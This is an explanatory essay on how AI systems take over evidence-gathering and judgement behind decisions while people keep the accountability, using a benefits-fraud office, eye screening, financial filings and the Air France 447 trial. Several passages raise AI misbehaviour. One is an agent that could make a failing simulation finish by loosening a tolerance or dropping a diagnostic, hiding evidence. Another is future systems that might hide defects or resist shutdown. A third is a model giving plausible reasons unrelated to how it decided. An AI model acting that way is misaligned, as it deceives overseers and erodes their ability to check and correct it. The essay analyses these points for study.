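# When AI systems do the epistemic work and people keep the accountability

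## The claim and its terms

Organisations increasingly rely on AI systems to gather and weigh the evidence behind decisions about people, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, whether a borrower will repay a loan, or whether a benefit claim is honest. The doctors, banks and agencies that sign off on those decisions are still accountable for them. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, describe a shift of epistemic labour, roughly the work of finding things out, from people to systems "without a matching transfer of accountability". The argument against this mismatch is that it is unfair to the people held accountable and leaves the people they make decisions about less safe.

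In an invented example, a benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week. It checks them for fraud with a product from a software vendor, which built the product on another company's model. The product flags 200 claims as suspicious. The office may suspend a payment only if a caseworker signs the suspension, and only one caseworker reviews the flags. Even if she does nothing else in a 40-hour week, she has 12 minutes for each flag. She reverses 4 flags and signs suspensions for the other 196.

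The company that made the model is the developer, the firm that sold the product is the vendor, and the office is the deployer. The caseworker is the reviewer, and the claimant whose money stops is the affected person.

An auditor who knew only that she had reversed 4 flags could not tell how carefully she had reviewed them. A careful caseworker would reverse 2% of flags if the product were right 98% of the time, but a hurried one might also reverse 2% because she had more or less stopped looking. Kasneci and Kasneci warn against conflating the two, since a high approval rate can come from a strong model or from ceremonial review.

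### What the work consists of

Epistemic labour, or epistemic work, means finding, interpreting, comparing and checking evidence, and deciding what to accept as true. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (Poudyal, 2026) also includes defining the problem, developing alternative solutions, validating references and modifying claims. Without the product, the caseworker would do most of this herself. She would have some idea of what fraud looks like, pull the bank records, notice that the address on the tenancy agreement is different, ring the claimant, hear that he moved in March, and make up her mind. With the product, other people have decided what counts as a sign of fraud, and software has done the searching and comparing before she opens the file. She still makes the final decision to accept or reject, and does whatever checking fits into 12 minutes.

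Software may not do epistemic work at all. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce plausible continuations of text without evaluating anything. It uses the term "epistemia" for the condition in which plausibility replaces evaluation and people have the experience of knowing without the labour of judging. If that is right, the work stopped being done rather than moving from the caseworker to a machine. The definition above still applies, because it covers the tasks that a sound decision requires, and the office treats a flag as though somebody had carried them out. The caseworker's position would be, if anything, worse, because she would be answering for a judgement that nobody had made.

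### Accountability and the senses of responsibility

Accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. In the standard definition, from the political scientist Mark Bovens, the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) starts from this definition. The caseworker's forum might be her manager or an appeal tribunal, and the office's might be a court, a legislature or the press. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes an early example from ancient Athens, where elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards the forum judges by and the process it uses to call for an explanation,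 and holds that the relation fails if any element is missing.

People also use the word more loosely. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, contrast accountability as a mechanism, which is Bovens's sense, with accountability as a virtue, a good quality that actors have to varying degrees. The virtue sense lets engineers speak of building "accountable AI" as a technical feature. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the stricter mechanism sense by asking whether a forum can request information from an agent, discuss it with the agent and sanction the agent, and concludes that too much of today's AI fails on all three counts.

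Answerability is the ability to give reasons for a decision. It is one part of accountability, though *LAAF* uses "answerability" for the whole relation. Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. Either can easily exist without the other. Suppose a tribunal asks a caseworker why she stopped a man's rent money, and she can say only that the screen showed a high score. She is accountable, since the tribunal can question and criticise her, but she has almost no answerability. The office may owe the man compensation however well she explains the decision.

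"Responsible" is a slipperier word still. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, take apart the sentence "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and find four senses in it, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. They then divide moral responsibility in two. If the caseworker suspends an honest claimant's payment, the senses apply like this:

| Sense | Meaning | In the benefits office |
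|---|---|---|
| Causal | A was a cause of O, though perhaps a minor one | Developer, vendor, office and caseworker all contributed, and so did the software |
| Role | A's position carries tasks or duties | The caseworker has the task of checking each flag |
| Legal liability | A is liable to a legal sanction for O | A court might order the office to compensate the claimant |
| Moral, as attributability | O was A's own voluntary doing, and A could have foreseen it | The suspension is hers in this sense if she could practically have refused and could have foreseen the harm |
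| Moral, as accountability | A deserves blame for O | She deserves blame if, in addition, she fell short of a duty or a standard of care |

According to Porter and colleagues, causing a harm is necessary for liability and for moral attributability, and breaching a duty or standard is necessary for blame, but neither is enough. The caseworker clearly satisfies the causal and role senses, since her name is on the letter and checking was her job, but it doesn't follow that she is to blame.

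### Knowledge and control

Philosophers usually give two conditions for blame, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The control condition is about whether the person had enough freedom or control in acting. As used here, it requires that she could have changed the outcome. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or could reasonably have known, what others blame her for.

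In the encyclopedia's example, a man named John presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. Most philosophers think he loses that excuse if his ignorance was his own fault, perhaps because he threw away the gym's operating booklet unread or ignored a warning sign above the button. The same reasoning applies to the caseworker. Suppose the product tends to flag people who share an address with a relative, and she does not know this. If her office circulated a note about the problem and she never opened it, she is at fault for her ignorance, as John is if he threw away the booklet. She has a much better excuse if the vendor knew about the problem and did not disclose it.

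Whether she has control is less clear. She can refuse to sign any of the 200 suspensions, so formally she controls every outcome. But to refuse responsibly she needs a reason, and finding one takes time that she may not have. Some philosophers also define the control condition differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes the view of John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a responsible person need not have had an alternative. She must instead have "guidance control", which means that the psychological process that produced her action was her own and was suitably responsive to reasons. On their view, her control depends partly on whether the way she reviews files would pick up a good reason to reverse a flag if the file contained one. Her 4 reversals suggest that it sometimes does, but they don't show how often it misses one.

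### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems now do much of the epistemic work behind decisions that people and organisations sign.
2. Holding someone accountable for a decision is fair only if they knew, or could reasonably have known, what was wrong with it, and could have made the outcome different.
3. Accountability for these decisions stays with the people and organisations that sign them.
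4. Nothing in the usual arrangements (review, documentation, training, explanations from the software) restores enough of the knowledge that the signers lost when the work moved.
5. Therefore the arrangement is unfair to those who answer, and it weakens safety, because the people whose job is to catch errors are badly placed to see them.

The second premise is moral. The other three are empirical, so their truth can vary between offices, although settling where accountability lies also means reading statutes and contracts. If the product flagged 20 claims a week, the caseworker would have two hours for each, and the premise that nothing restores her knowledge would look doubtful. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) treats making that premise false as a duty of organisations. It says that where an AI system only analyses and presents information, a human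 in theory still makes the decision, and the regulated organisation is responsible for preventing rubber-stamping through training and internal processes.

The first of two objections to the moral premise comes from philosophers who justify holding people responsible by the good it does. They might accept holding the office to account for errors it could not have foreseen, if this pushes the office to buy better software. The philosopher R. Jay Wallace replies that blame properly concerns the person who did wrong, whereas a concern with good effects extends to anyone our responses might influence. In exceptional cases, that concern could even give us reason to treat someone as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent.

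The other objection is that accountability often does not require fault. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) observe in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that an accountable actor may be someone who is not directly responsible for the harm but has ample money, can explain what happened, or holds a senior position. An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs, and some product liability does not depend on fault. So the premise is much stronger as a claim about blaming the caseworker than as a claim about making the office pay. It can support the conclusion about unfairness only if it is restricted to blame and to penalties that express blame.

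The conclusion about safety does not depend on the moral premise. It does assume that people used to catch errors and that nothing else catches them now, which the numbered list leaves out. A product that made far fewer mistakes than an unaided caseworker might make claimants safer even while it put the caseworker using it in an unfair position. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest that a system that performs acceptably most of the time can wear down people's ability to notice when it does not, which is a reason for pessimism about safety. They offer this as a synthesis of earlier research and do not estimate how common the problem is.

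### Mismatch and responsibility gap

The mismatch is easy to confuse with a responsibility gap. In the mismatch, an AI system does the epistemic work while a person remains accountable for the result, and so has to answer for it without having had the relevant knowledge. A responsibility gap is a case in which harm occurs and nobody can fairly answer for it. The term "responsibility gap" goes back to a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, and philosophers still disagree about whether such gaps exist.

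The mismatch exists in the benefits office every week, even when all 196 suspensions are correct. A gap would open only if a suspension were wrong and an honest inquiry into the caseworker, the office, the vendor and the developer found that none of them could fairly be blamed. In the earlier case, where the vendor knew about the shared addresses and kept quiet, there is no gap because the vendor can fairly be blamed. The mismatch remains, and the practical problem is that the wrong person is before the tribunal.

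### Where the argument comes from

The argument has no canonical text. Its oldest strand is the problem of "many hands", which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied to computing in the 1990s. According to Cooper and colleagues, she saw that when many people contribute to a harm, those closest to causing it are often not those who made the decisions, and she found this problem at four levels. First, no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions. Second, separate groups of engineers write separate modules, often on top of code from elsewhere. Third, the finished program depends on other programs. Fourth, the fault may lie in the hardware, or where hardware and software meet.

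The usual illustration is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and poor follow-up of accident reports among the causes. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who investigated the accidents, found it hard to blame any one person.

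Nissenbaum described three further barriers to accountability: developers excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer itself, and software companies own their products while disclaiming liability for them. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning has strengthened all four barriers, partly because a developer can now build on a ready-made model that is itself the work of many hands. Cobbe and colleagues extend the analysis to supply chains in which each company keeps control of its own component. The mismatch adds to this work by explaining why a forum that struggles to find the right person among many hands may settle for the caseworker who signed the decision.

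The other strands are the philosophy of responsibility, psychological research on how far people rely on machines, the law and, more recently, linguistic evidence. Poudyal analysed 366 titles and abstracts from research on generative AI in higher education, published between November 2022 and August 2026. Terms for AI were the most frequent actor labels, appearing 2,050 times, compared with 25 for the companies that provide or develop it, yet no sentence explicitly assigned responsibility to AI. Responsibility fell mostly on educators, institutions and policy, or on nobody in particular. The study covers one academic field, and its word counts reflect how scholars write, which may differ from how universities divide the work.

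The newest strand concerns agents, AI systems that receive a goal from a user, choose their own means and act without approval at each step. Reed and colleagues argue that regulation has assumed that the people who carry out an activity both know its risks and can control them, and that agents undermine both assumptions. An office that replaced its fraud product with an agent could let the agent suspend payments directly, without the 12-minute review or the signature. The claimant would still take his complaint to the office.

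## What epistemic work passes to AI systems

An office that buys a fraud product hands over less of a decision than one that lets an agent suspend payments by itself. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The fraud product automates nearly all of the first two functions and leaves the third to the caseworker, at least formally, while the agent automates all four.

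The model starts after somebody has decided what the information is for, and it ends with the action. It has no separate stage for framing (deciding what question the system should answer) or verification (checking that the evidence supports the result). People can approve a machine's proposal without looking at the evidence behind it, as a hurried caseworker might, so the human approval allowed for at the model's intermediate levels doesn't guarantee verification.

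In *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that people's effort should now move towards these two kinds of work. They rely mostly on experiments, and concede that field data from the labour market barely show such a move so far.

The third function is also worth splitting into recommending and deciding, because software can do all the recommending while a person still decides by signing. That gives seven stages: framing, gathering, interpreting, recommending, deciding, acting and verifying.

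### A negative eye screen

*When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes a resident (a doctor in specialist training) who is reading the retina of a 58-year-old patient. The patient has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years but has no history of diabetic retinopathy, the retinal damage that diabetes can cause. A primary-care clinic has already screened the patient with IDx-DR, software that uses a photograph of the back of the eye to decide whether a patient needs a referral. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR to make this decision without a physician's review, a first for diagnostic software in any specialty. The screen was negative, and the resident has to decide whether to rely on it.

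Most of the framing happened before the patient arrived. The developer chose the question, roughly whether the photograph shows enough diabetic damage to need a specialist, and whose images the software would learn from. Experts labelled those images, and the labels reflect their disagreements. The resident can still ask whether the developer's question is the right one for this patient. If the patient had come in with headaches, a negative screen for diabetic damage might have little to do with the complaint.

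The software works from a photograph. This one met the system's acceptance criteria, but its quality was near the bottom of the range on which the system was validated. The resident can notice this and can also collect information the photograph leaves out, such as the patient's history.

The software does all of the interpreting, and the resident cannot follow how. The resident can find out only how often the software is right in general. In its main trial, it caught 87.2% of the people who had the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who did not. How far to believe a negative result also depends on how common the disease is among patients like this one. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have it. The software would clear about 829 people, of whom about 13 would be ill, or 1 in 65. If 300 in 1,000 had it, the software would clear about 673 people and be wrong about 38 of them, or 1 in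 18. The trial deliberately recruited extra patients with the disease, so the resident can't simply use the rate among its participants. Someone with 15 years of diabetes may belong in a riskier group than the clinic's average patient, and the resident has to work that out.

The software recommends no referral. In a primary-care office with no eye doctor at hand, staff can act on this recommendation directly. Here, the resident first decides whether to accept it.

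Verification is the hardest stage. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a clinician who receives only a referral decision and an image has no way to check one against the other. The resident can interpret the image again, but that doesn't check the software's interpretation, and it uses up the time the software saved. Few doctors seem to feel ready for this work. In a national survey of ophthalmologists and residents that Hanhart and Zohar cite, fewer than one in six considered themselves prepared for AI.

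The official approval, the hospital's decision to buy the system and the published trial are good reasons to trust the people and institutions behind it. But Hanhart and Zohar insist that none of them settles whether the resident should rely on this result for this patient. Those credentials are based on how the system performed across a population, and the resident has to decide for one person.

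That argument can seem to apply equally to diagnostic tests and radiologists, since they also have track records over many patients. Hanhart and Zohar accept that doctors have always relied on colleagues whose reasoning they could not fully inspect. The difference, they argue, is that a doctor in doubt can question a colleague, argue with them and hold them responsible. A colleague's errors are also mostly unrelated from one patient to the next, whereas a model tends to fail on whole groups that were underrepresented in its training data, in every institution that uses it. Doctors usually consult a colleague when they are unsure, while the software produces a result for every case before anyone asks for one.

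So far the case has involved one system, but a single visit to an eye clinic may involve several. For instance, one may screen the photograph, another outline the layers of the retina on a scan, and a third draft the clinical note, with the doctor signing at the end. Hanhart and Zohar argue that a clinician who "cannot say which part of a diagnosis they produced" cannot carry out the supervision that law and professional ethics require. They propose that trainees map what each system contributed and name the last point at which a person exercised independent judgement. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often clinicians lose track in this way, but it gives a reason to expect trouble, since no existing habit of clinical reasoning involves keeping such a record.

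### Finding evidence and using it

AI systems can take over gathering information while people continue to interpret it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes ChatEHR, a Stanford Medicine tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's medical records. One physician reported that it found critical information buried in a cancer patient's file, which helped a team of specialists, including six pathologists, reach a definitive diagnosis.

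In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu and Liu (2026) tested whether the information that language models find in company filings influences their judgement about whether to sell the shares. For each of twelve American companies, they wrote a realistic risk disclosure, such as a large settlement payment, and placed it in a filing. They then compared the model's judgement with its average judgement when neutral text of the same length replaced the disclosure. The difference measures how much the disclosure influenced the model. In separate sessions, they asked the model about the disclosure to see whether it could find the facts.

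For Liu and Liu's main model, the disclosure raised the probability of a "sell" by 3.2 percentage points in a short filing of 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). They then padded the filing with unrelated text. Somewhere between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, the disclosure's effect became indistinguishable from that of the neutral text, and it stayed that way up to 128,000. Even at that length, the model could still report the disclosure correctly for all twelve companies. A smaller test with real disclosures in twenty complete annual reports showed the same pattern.

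The draft is very preliminary, and the gap depends on the model and how it is used. The largest openly available model in the study still responded to the disclosure at full length. For the main model, a short structured restatement of the key facts just before the judgement raised the effect at 128,000 tokens to 8.5 points. Having the model summarise the document in pieces and judge from the summaries, a common shortcut, removed the effect even in short filings, because the summaries left the disclosure out.

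An analyst checking a recommendation before signing it might ask the system whether the company has a large settlement to pay, get the right answer, and reasonably conclude that the recommendation took the settlement into account. In these experiments, that conclusion would often have been wrong.

### Know-what and know-how

A correct interpretation may be only part of what an expert does. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent eleven months in the radiology department of a large American hospital they call Urbanside, watching managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluate five AI tools. The tools outlined brain tumours, estimated the age of children's bones, assessed mammograms and breast ultrasounds, and sorted chest X-rays by urgency. All five came with impressive accuracy figures but disappointed when the hospital tried them on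 its own cases. One manager said of the brain tumour tool, "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it."

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing two kinds of knowledge. Know-what is knowledge that people can write down, such as the verdict that a lesion is benign. Know-how is the practical skill of reaching such verdicts, which experts build through experience and cannot fully put into words. Developers had trained and tested the tools on "ground truth" labels, which were experts' verdicts on past images, so the tools learned from the experts' know-what. The mammogram tool, for example, worked from a single mammogram, while a radiologist who is unsure about a mammogram may turn to an ultrasound, order a biopsy or look at the patient's longer history.

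The pilots are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the hospital scored the tools largely against its own radiologists. For bone age, it treated the average of two senior radiologists' readings as the correct answer, even though hospitals use different reference atlases and the same radiologist can give different answers on different days. Some of the "errors" may therefore have been differences of convention between hospitals, as one manager wondered. A tumour outline that includes the scalp is much harder to explain this way.

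Know-how also covers more of the seven stages than interpretation alone. Lebovitz and colleagues count the ability to structure a problem and tell what is relevant to it as part of an expert's know-how, and this ability belongs to the framing stage. Ordering a second kind of scan to settle a doubt is part of verification. A tool that takes over the verdict still leaves this work to people, possibly to someone with less time or skill for it than the expert who used to do the whole job.

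Software can be very useful to people with know-how even if it has none itself. Hanhart and Zohar describe a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised the share of cancers detected by breast screening from 73.8% to 80.5%, without increasing false alarms.

The boundary has probably also shifted since 2019, when Lebovitz and colleagues made their observations. Margondai and colleagues report a 2025 study in which a system built from several model calls correctly diagnosed 80 to 85.5% of 304 difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. They discount the result heavily because researchers affiliated with Microsoft were testing a Microsoft system, the cases were extreme, and the physicians were generalists who could not use search engines or ask colleagues.

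### How much work could move

*The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do across the whole economy. Two language models made by Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, an American database that describes what people do in each occupation. The models saw one task at a time and chose one of four levels for how much of it an AI agent could carry out with the technology publicly available in October 2026 and no robot body. They disagreed on about a third of the tasks, and in those cases the lower level counted.

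| Level | What the agent can do | Share of task statements |
|---|---|---|
| L0, no meaningful role | Cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task | 25.9% |
| L1, augmentation | Assists step by step while a person produces the output | 24.1% |
| L2, partial delegation | Completes substantial parts alone, but a person must do an essential step or review the work | 47.6% |
| L3, full delegation | Completes the whole task to a competent worker's standard, and a person only assigns it and accepts the result | 2.4% |

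The mismatch is most likely to arise at L2, where an agent does much of the task and a person stays involved. L2 covers two different situations. In one, the person does an essential part of the work, such as examining the patient. In the other, the agent does all the work and the person only reviews it. The caseworker in the benefits office is much closer to the second situation, and the index does not show how common that situation is.

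The percentages also count task statements about physical work, including many about lifting, sewing and pouring concrete, so they don't measure epistemic work specifically. When Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weight the ratings by global employment, 35.2% of task time reaches L2 or L3, and 2.5% reaches L3. Desk work scores far higher, with 69.9% of professionals' work reaching at least L2, though very little reaches L3.

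Accountability itself is part of the reason. The raters flagged tasks that a person must perform or sign because of law, licensing or liability, and these made up 44.8% of professionals' work but only 10.8% of clerical work. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño give the example of a radiology report, which stays at L1 or L2 because a licensed radiologist has to read the images and sign. This is hard to reconcile with their instruction to judge only what is technically possible, regardless of what the law allows. If some tasks are at L2 only because they need a signature, the 2.4% figure understates what agents could finish alone.

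Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño show that asking models what models can do is an unreliable method, because the answer depends on the model and the prompt. By Sonnet's ratings alone, 35.3% of the world's task time is at least partly delegable, compared with 51.4% by Haiku's. When a standard prompt described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools, the share of the same 1,500 tasks that it rated L2 or above rose from 37.6% to 56.8%.

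A check by people offers some reassurance about the models' ratings, though less than the original plan would have. Three independent raters were to score 1,500 tasks. Instead, one of the two authors led a group that scored 300 without seeing the models' ratings. The group chose the same level as the models on 71% of them. Of the 50 tasks the group put at L3, the models put 42 at L2. Both levels mean that an agent could do most of the work, but they differ on whether a person still needs to check it. So the 2.4% depends heavily on a judgement about how much checking a task needs, and reasonable people may disagree about that.

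Another approach is to give AI systems real work and have professionals grade it. OpenAI did this in 2025 with GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. According to Margondai and colleagues, professionals with an average of fourteen years' experience compared the models' work with an expert's without knowing which was which. They judged the best model's work at least as good as the expert's in just under half of the tasks. OpenAI was reporting on its own field, and the graders did not always agree. Performance had roughly tripled since the previous generation of models, so the result was out of date almost at once. Margondai and colleagues are more critical of the popular claim that models do such tasks about a hundred times faster and more cheaply than people. That comparison counts only the cost of running the model and leaves out the cost of framing the task, verifying the output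 and fitting it into a workflow.

### How much has moved

In a Pew Research Center survey cited by Margondai and colleagues, 21% of American workers said in late 2025 that at least some of their work was done with AI, up from 16% a year earlier. The figure covers every occupation and counts someone who polishes an email the same as someone who lets a model read a case file. It shows roughly how many people use AI at work, but not which stages of their work they have handed over.

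Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño compare their ratings with records of how people use Claude. Across 101 countries, use per working-age adult has a correlation of 0.86 with the share of delegable work, where 1 would be a perfect match. Across occupations, the correlation is 0.69. The comparisons are not fully independent, because Anthropic both made the AI raters and supplied the usage data. The data also cover only conversations, so they don't show whether a doctor who asks Claude about a drug interaction then looks it up elsewhere.

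Margondai and colleagues cite a Danish study of 25,000 workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI, which found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours two years after chatbots arrived. A good deal of epistemic work could still have passed to AI systems in that time. The caseworker in the benefits office, for example, would earn the same salary for the same 40-hour week with or without the fraud product, although she would do very different work.

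Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño describe their index as an upper bound on delegation, since many tasks an agent could do will stay with people because of cost, lack of access to systems or unwillingness to answer for the result. But organisations can also delegate work that software does badly. Hanhart and Zohar mention the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested the model, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis.

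## Why accountability stays with people

When software misses a patient with sepsis, the hospital can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. The doctor who relied on it can be struck off a professional register, sued or made to face the patient's family, none of which can happen to the software. Accountability stays with people partly because software cannot answer for the mistake in the doctor's place. Existing rules also give duties to people and firms, and blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to the harm, whether or not a rule assigns it to them.

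### What software lacks

*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The agent can read the output, change the settings and rerun the simulation. It could get the run to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reveals the problem, but either change would hide evidence that the scientists need. A human scientist could cheat in the same way, but the risk that her colleagues would find out and her career would suffer might deter her. The agent has no career to lose, and although engineers can correct it afterwards, they would be repairing a tool rather than imposing a sanction.

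DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry. The AI system selects the action, but the people and institutions around it bear the consequences of a bad choice. He distinguishes accountability from alignment, which means training a system to behave as its makers intend. Alignment can make a bad action less likely, but it gives the system no stake in avoiding one. Liability gives the company a reason to take care, but it affects the agent only through the controls the company installs.

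One objection is that we have always held the makers and users of autopilots and medical devices accountable, never the devices themselves, and that this seems to be enough. DeBardeleben concedes most of this, but he replies that liability comes after the harm, so a company has to turn it into controls that work beforehand, such as separate approval for sensitive actions and a way to undo them. He also thinks it possible that future systems will care about their own survival or reputation and so respond to penalties, but a system with something to lose might also hide its defects or resist shutdown.

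The argument works best for deliberate shortcuts. The scientist who loosens a tolerance knows what she is doing, and fear of discovery might well stop her. Fear helps much less when a caseworker has 12 minutes for a file and cannot tell a good fraud flag from a bad one. The asymmetry explains why people bear the consequences, but it doesn't show that those consequences do any good in cases like the caseworker's.

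Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that some arrangements of people, institutions and AI systems make accountability impossible, however hard people try. They treat being accountable as a status that an institution confers, like being a company director, and one that makes sense only for someone who can justify their conduct, submit to judgement and face consequences. AI systems can do none of these things. One of the 27 AI professionals whose interviews they analysed compared an AI system to a dog whose owner gets sued when it bites someone.

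Courts convict companies even though a company cannot be imprisoned. A fine can punish a company because the law treats the company as a person, it owns property, and its managers mind losing that property. A legislature could in principle give an AI system legal personality and a fund for paying damages. The fund would compensate victims, but it would deter the system only if the prospect of losing money changed how the system acted. Otherwise, only the people who had put up the money would feel the loss. Lawmakers could therefore remove the legal obstacle, but AI systems' lack of any stake in the outcome is a feature of the systems themselves.

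Accountability also involves giving reasons. A chatbot can write a fluent justification for almost anything, but in the experiments with company filings, a model could accurately report a fact that had no detectable influence on its judgement. A tribunal that questioned such a system might therefore hear a plausible account that had little to do with how the system reached its result. If the account turned out to be false, the tribunal would still need to find a person who had vouched for it.

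### Duties that attach to people and firms

In American malpractice law, the traditional question is whether a physician used the skill and knowledge that physicians normally possess. In some jurisdictions, the question is now what a reasonable physician would have done, according to Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer's *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). Under either standard, the software is relevant only as something the physician used. NHS England is more direct in its guidance, requiring a healthcare professional to take the final decision and warning that the clinician may be legally accountable for it, according to Lawton, Morgan and colleagues' *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (2024).

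Doctors have professional duties that software companies do not. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, point out that clinicians work under codes of conduct and can lose their careers at a fitness-to-practise hearing, whereas no professional regulator can penalise a software company in the same way. When a patient is harmed, a forum for judging the doctor already exists, but the patient would have to take the company to court.

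Vendors have good reason to leave accountability with the people who use their systems. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, ranked treatments for cancer patients. Smith and colleagues quote an IBM consultant who said that Watson "does not make decisions on what a doctor should do" and only made recommendations. They think this framing is convenient for the vendor because it leaves the doctor with the burden of every recommendation, whether she follows it or not.

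Lawyers face a similar duty, though checking is much easier for them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York federal case, a lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and it invented several judicial decisions. A colleague signed the brief that cited them. In 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file. He also found that they had acted in bad faith, partly because they stood by the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. The chatbot had done the epistemic work, but the lawyers could have discovered the problem in minutes by searching a legal database.

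Scientific journals have had to decide whether an AI system that does much of the work on a paper can be listed as an author. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many journals follow, requires an author to contribute substantially to the research, help write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for the work. A language model might do much of the first two, but the committee excludes chatbots because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It holds the human authors responsible for any AI-generated material they submit. A human author need not have done every part of the research, but she must make sure that someone investigates any doubts about it. She can refer doubts about one part to the co-author who did it, but not if a model did that part.

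British financial regulation places accountability further up the organisation. Under the Senior Managers regime, which began with banks in 2016, firms assign areas of their business to named senior managers. If a firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the regulator can penalise the manager if they failed to take reasonable steps, for someone in their position, to prevent it. The manager need not have made the decision that broke the rule, or even known about it. At a bank that uses an AI system's assessments to decide on loans, an investigation would probably focus much more on how the manager had the system tested and monitored than on any single loan.

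The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), one of the regulators that enforce the regime, examined the future of AI in retail financial services in its 2026 Mills Review. AI makes it harder to tell what counts as reasonable steps. A manager can ask for test results before buying a credit model, but it is less clear what she should do about a system that its developer keeps changing, or an agent that acts before anyone has checked its decisions.

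These rules take some account of what people could have known. Malpractice law and the Senior Managers regime both judge people by what a reasonable person in their position would have done, a standard that includes something close to the epistemic condition. The outcome then depends heavily on how much time and information the forum assumes that reasonable person has. A tribunal could compare the caseworker with someone who has 12 minutes and a risk score, or with someone who has an afternoon and the whole file. It would find fault with her far more often under the second comparison.

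### The nearest human

Rules alone don't determine where blame goes. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents in automated systems and their press coverage, and found that responsibility could fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who takes the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A column in The Observer on Elish's work lists three examples: the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France jet, and the safety driver of a self-driving Uber.

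Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. As AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) recounts, ice blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Alarms sounded and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had no training for such an emergency at high altitude, put the plane into a climb, and it stalled. The official investigation listed pilot error and the frozen sensors among several causes. Air France and Airbus have consistently blamed the pilots. But AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) recalls an earlier Associated Press investigation, which found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of sensor since at least 2002.

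In 2023, a French court acquitted Air France and Airbus of manslaughter over a 2009 plane crash. It accepted that they had made mistakes but found no proof that these caused the crash. *Air France, Airbus found guilty of manslaughter in 2009 plane crash* (Bir, 2026) reports that the companies remained civilly liable. In May 2026, an appeal court reversed the acquittal and held them "solely and entirely responsible". The presiding judge said that the lower court had overlooked the chain of causes within which the pilots acted. The court fined each company the maximum of €225,000, and both said they would appeal.

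In one of the standard examples of a moral crumple zone, a court has now put all the blame on the companies and none on the pilots. This doesn't refute Elish, whose concept covers public blame as well as court judgments. The pilots died in the crash, and for almost 17 years the companies could point to the crew while having no criminal conviction themselves. But the ruling suggests that blame can move away from the nearest human if a forum has enough time and evidence to trace what happened. The appeal trial lasted eight weeks and the judgment ran to more than 400 pages, and a benefits tribunal is unlikely to examine a suspended rent payment in anywhere near that much detail.

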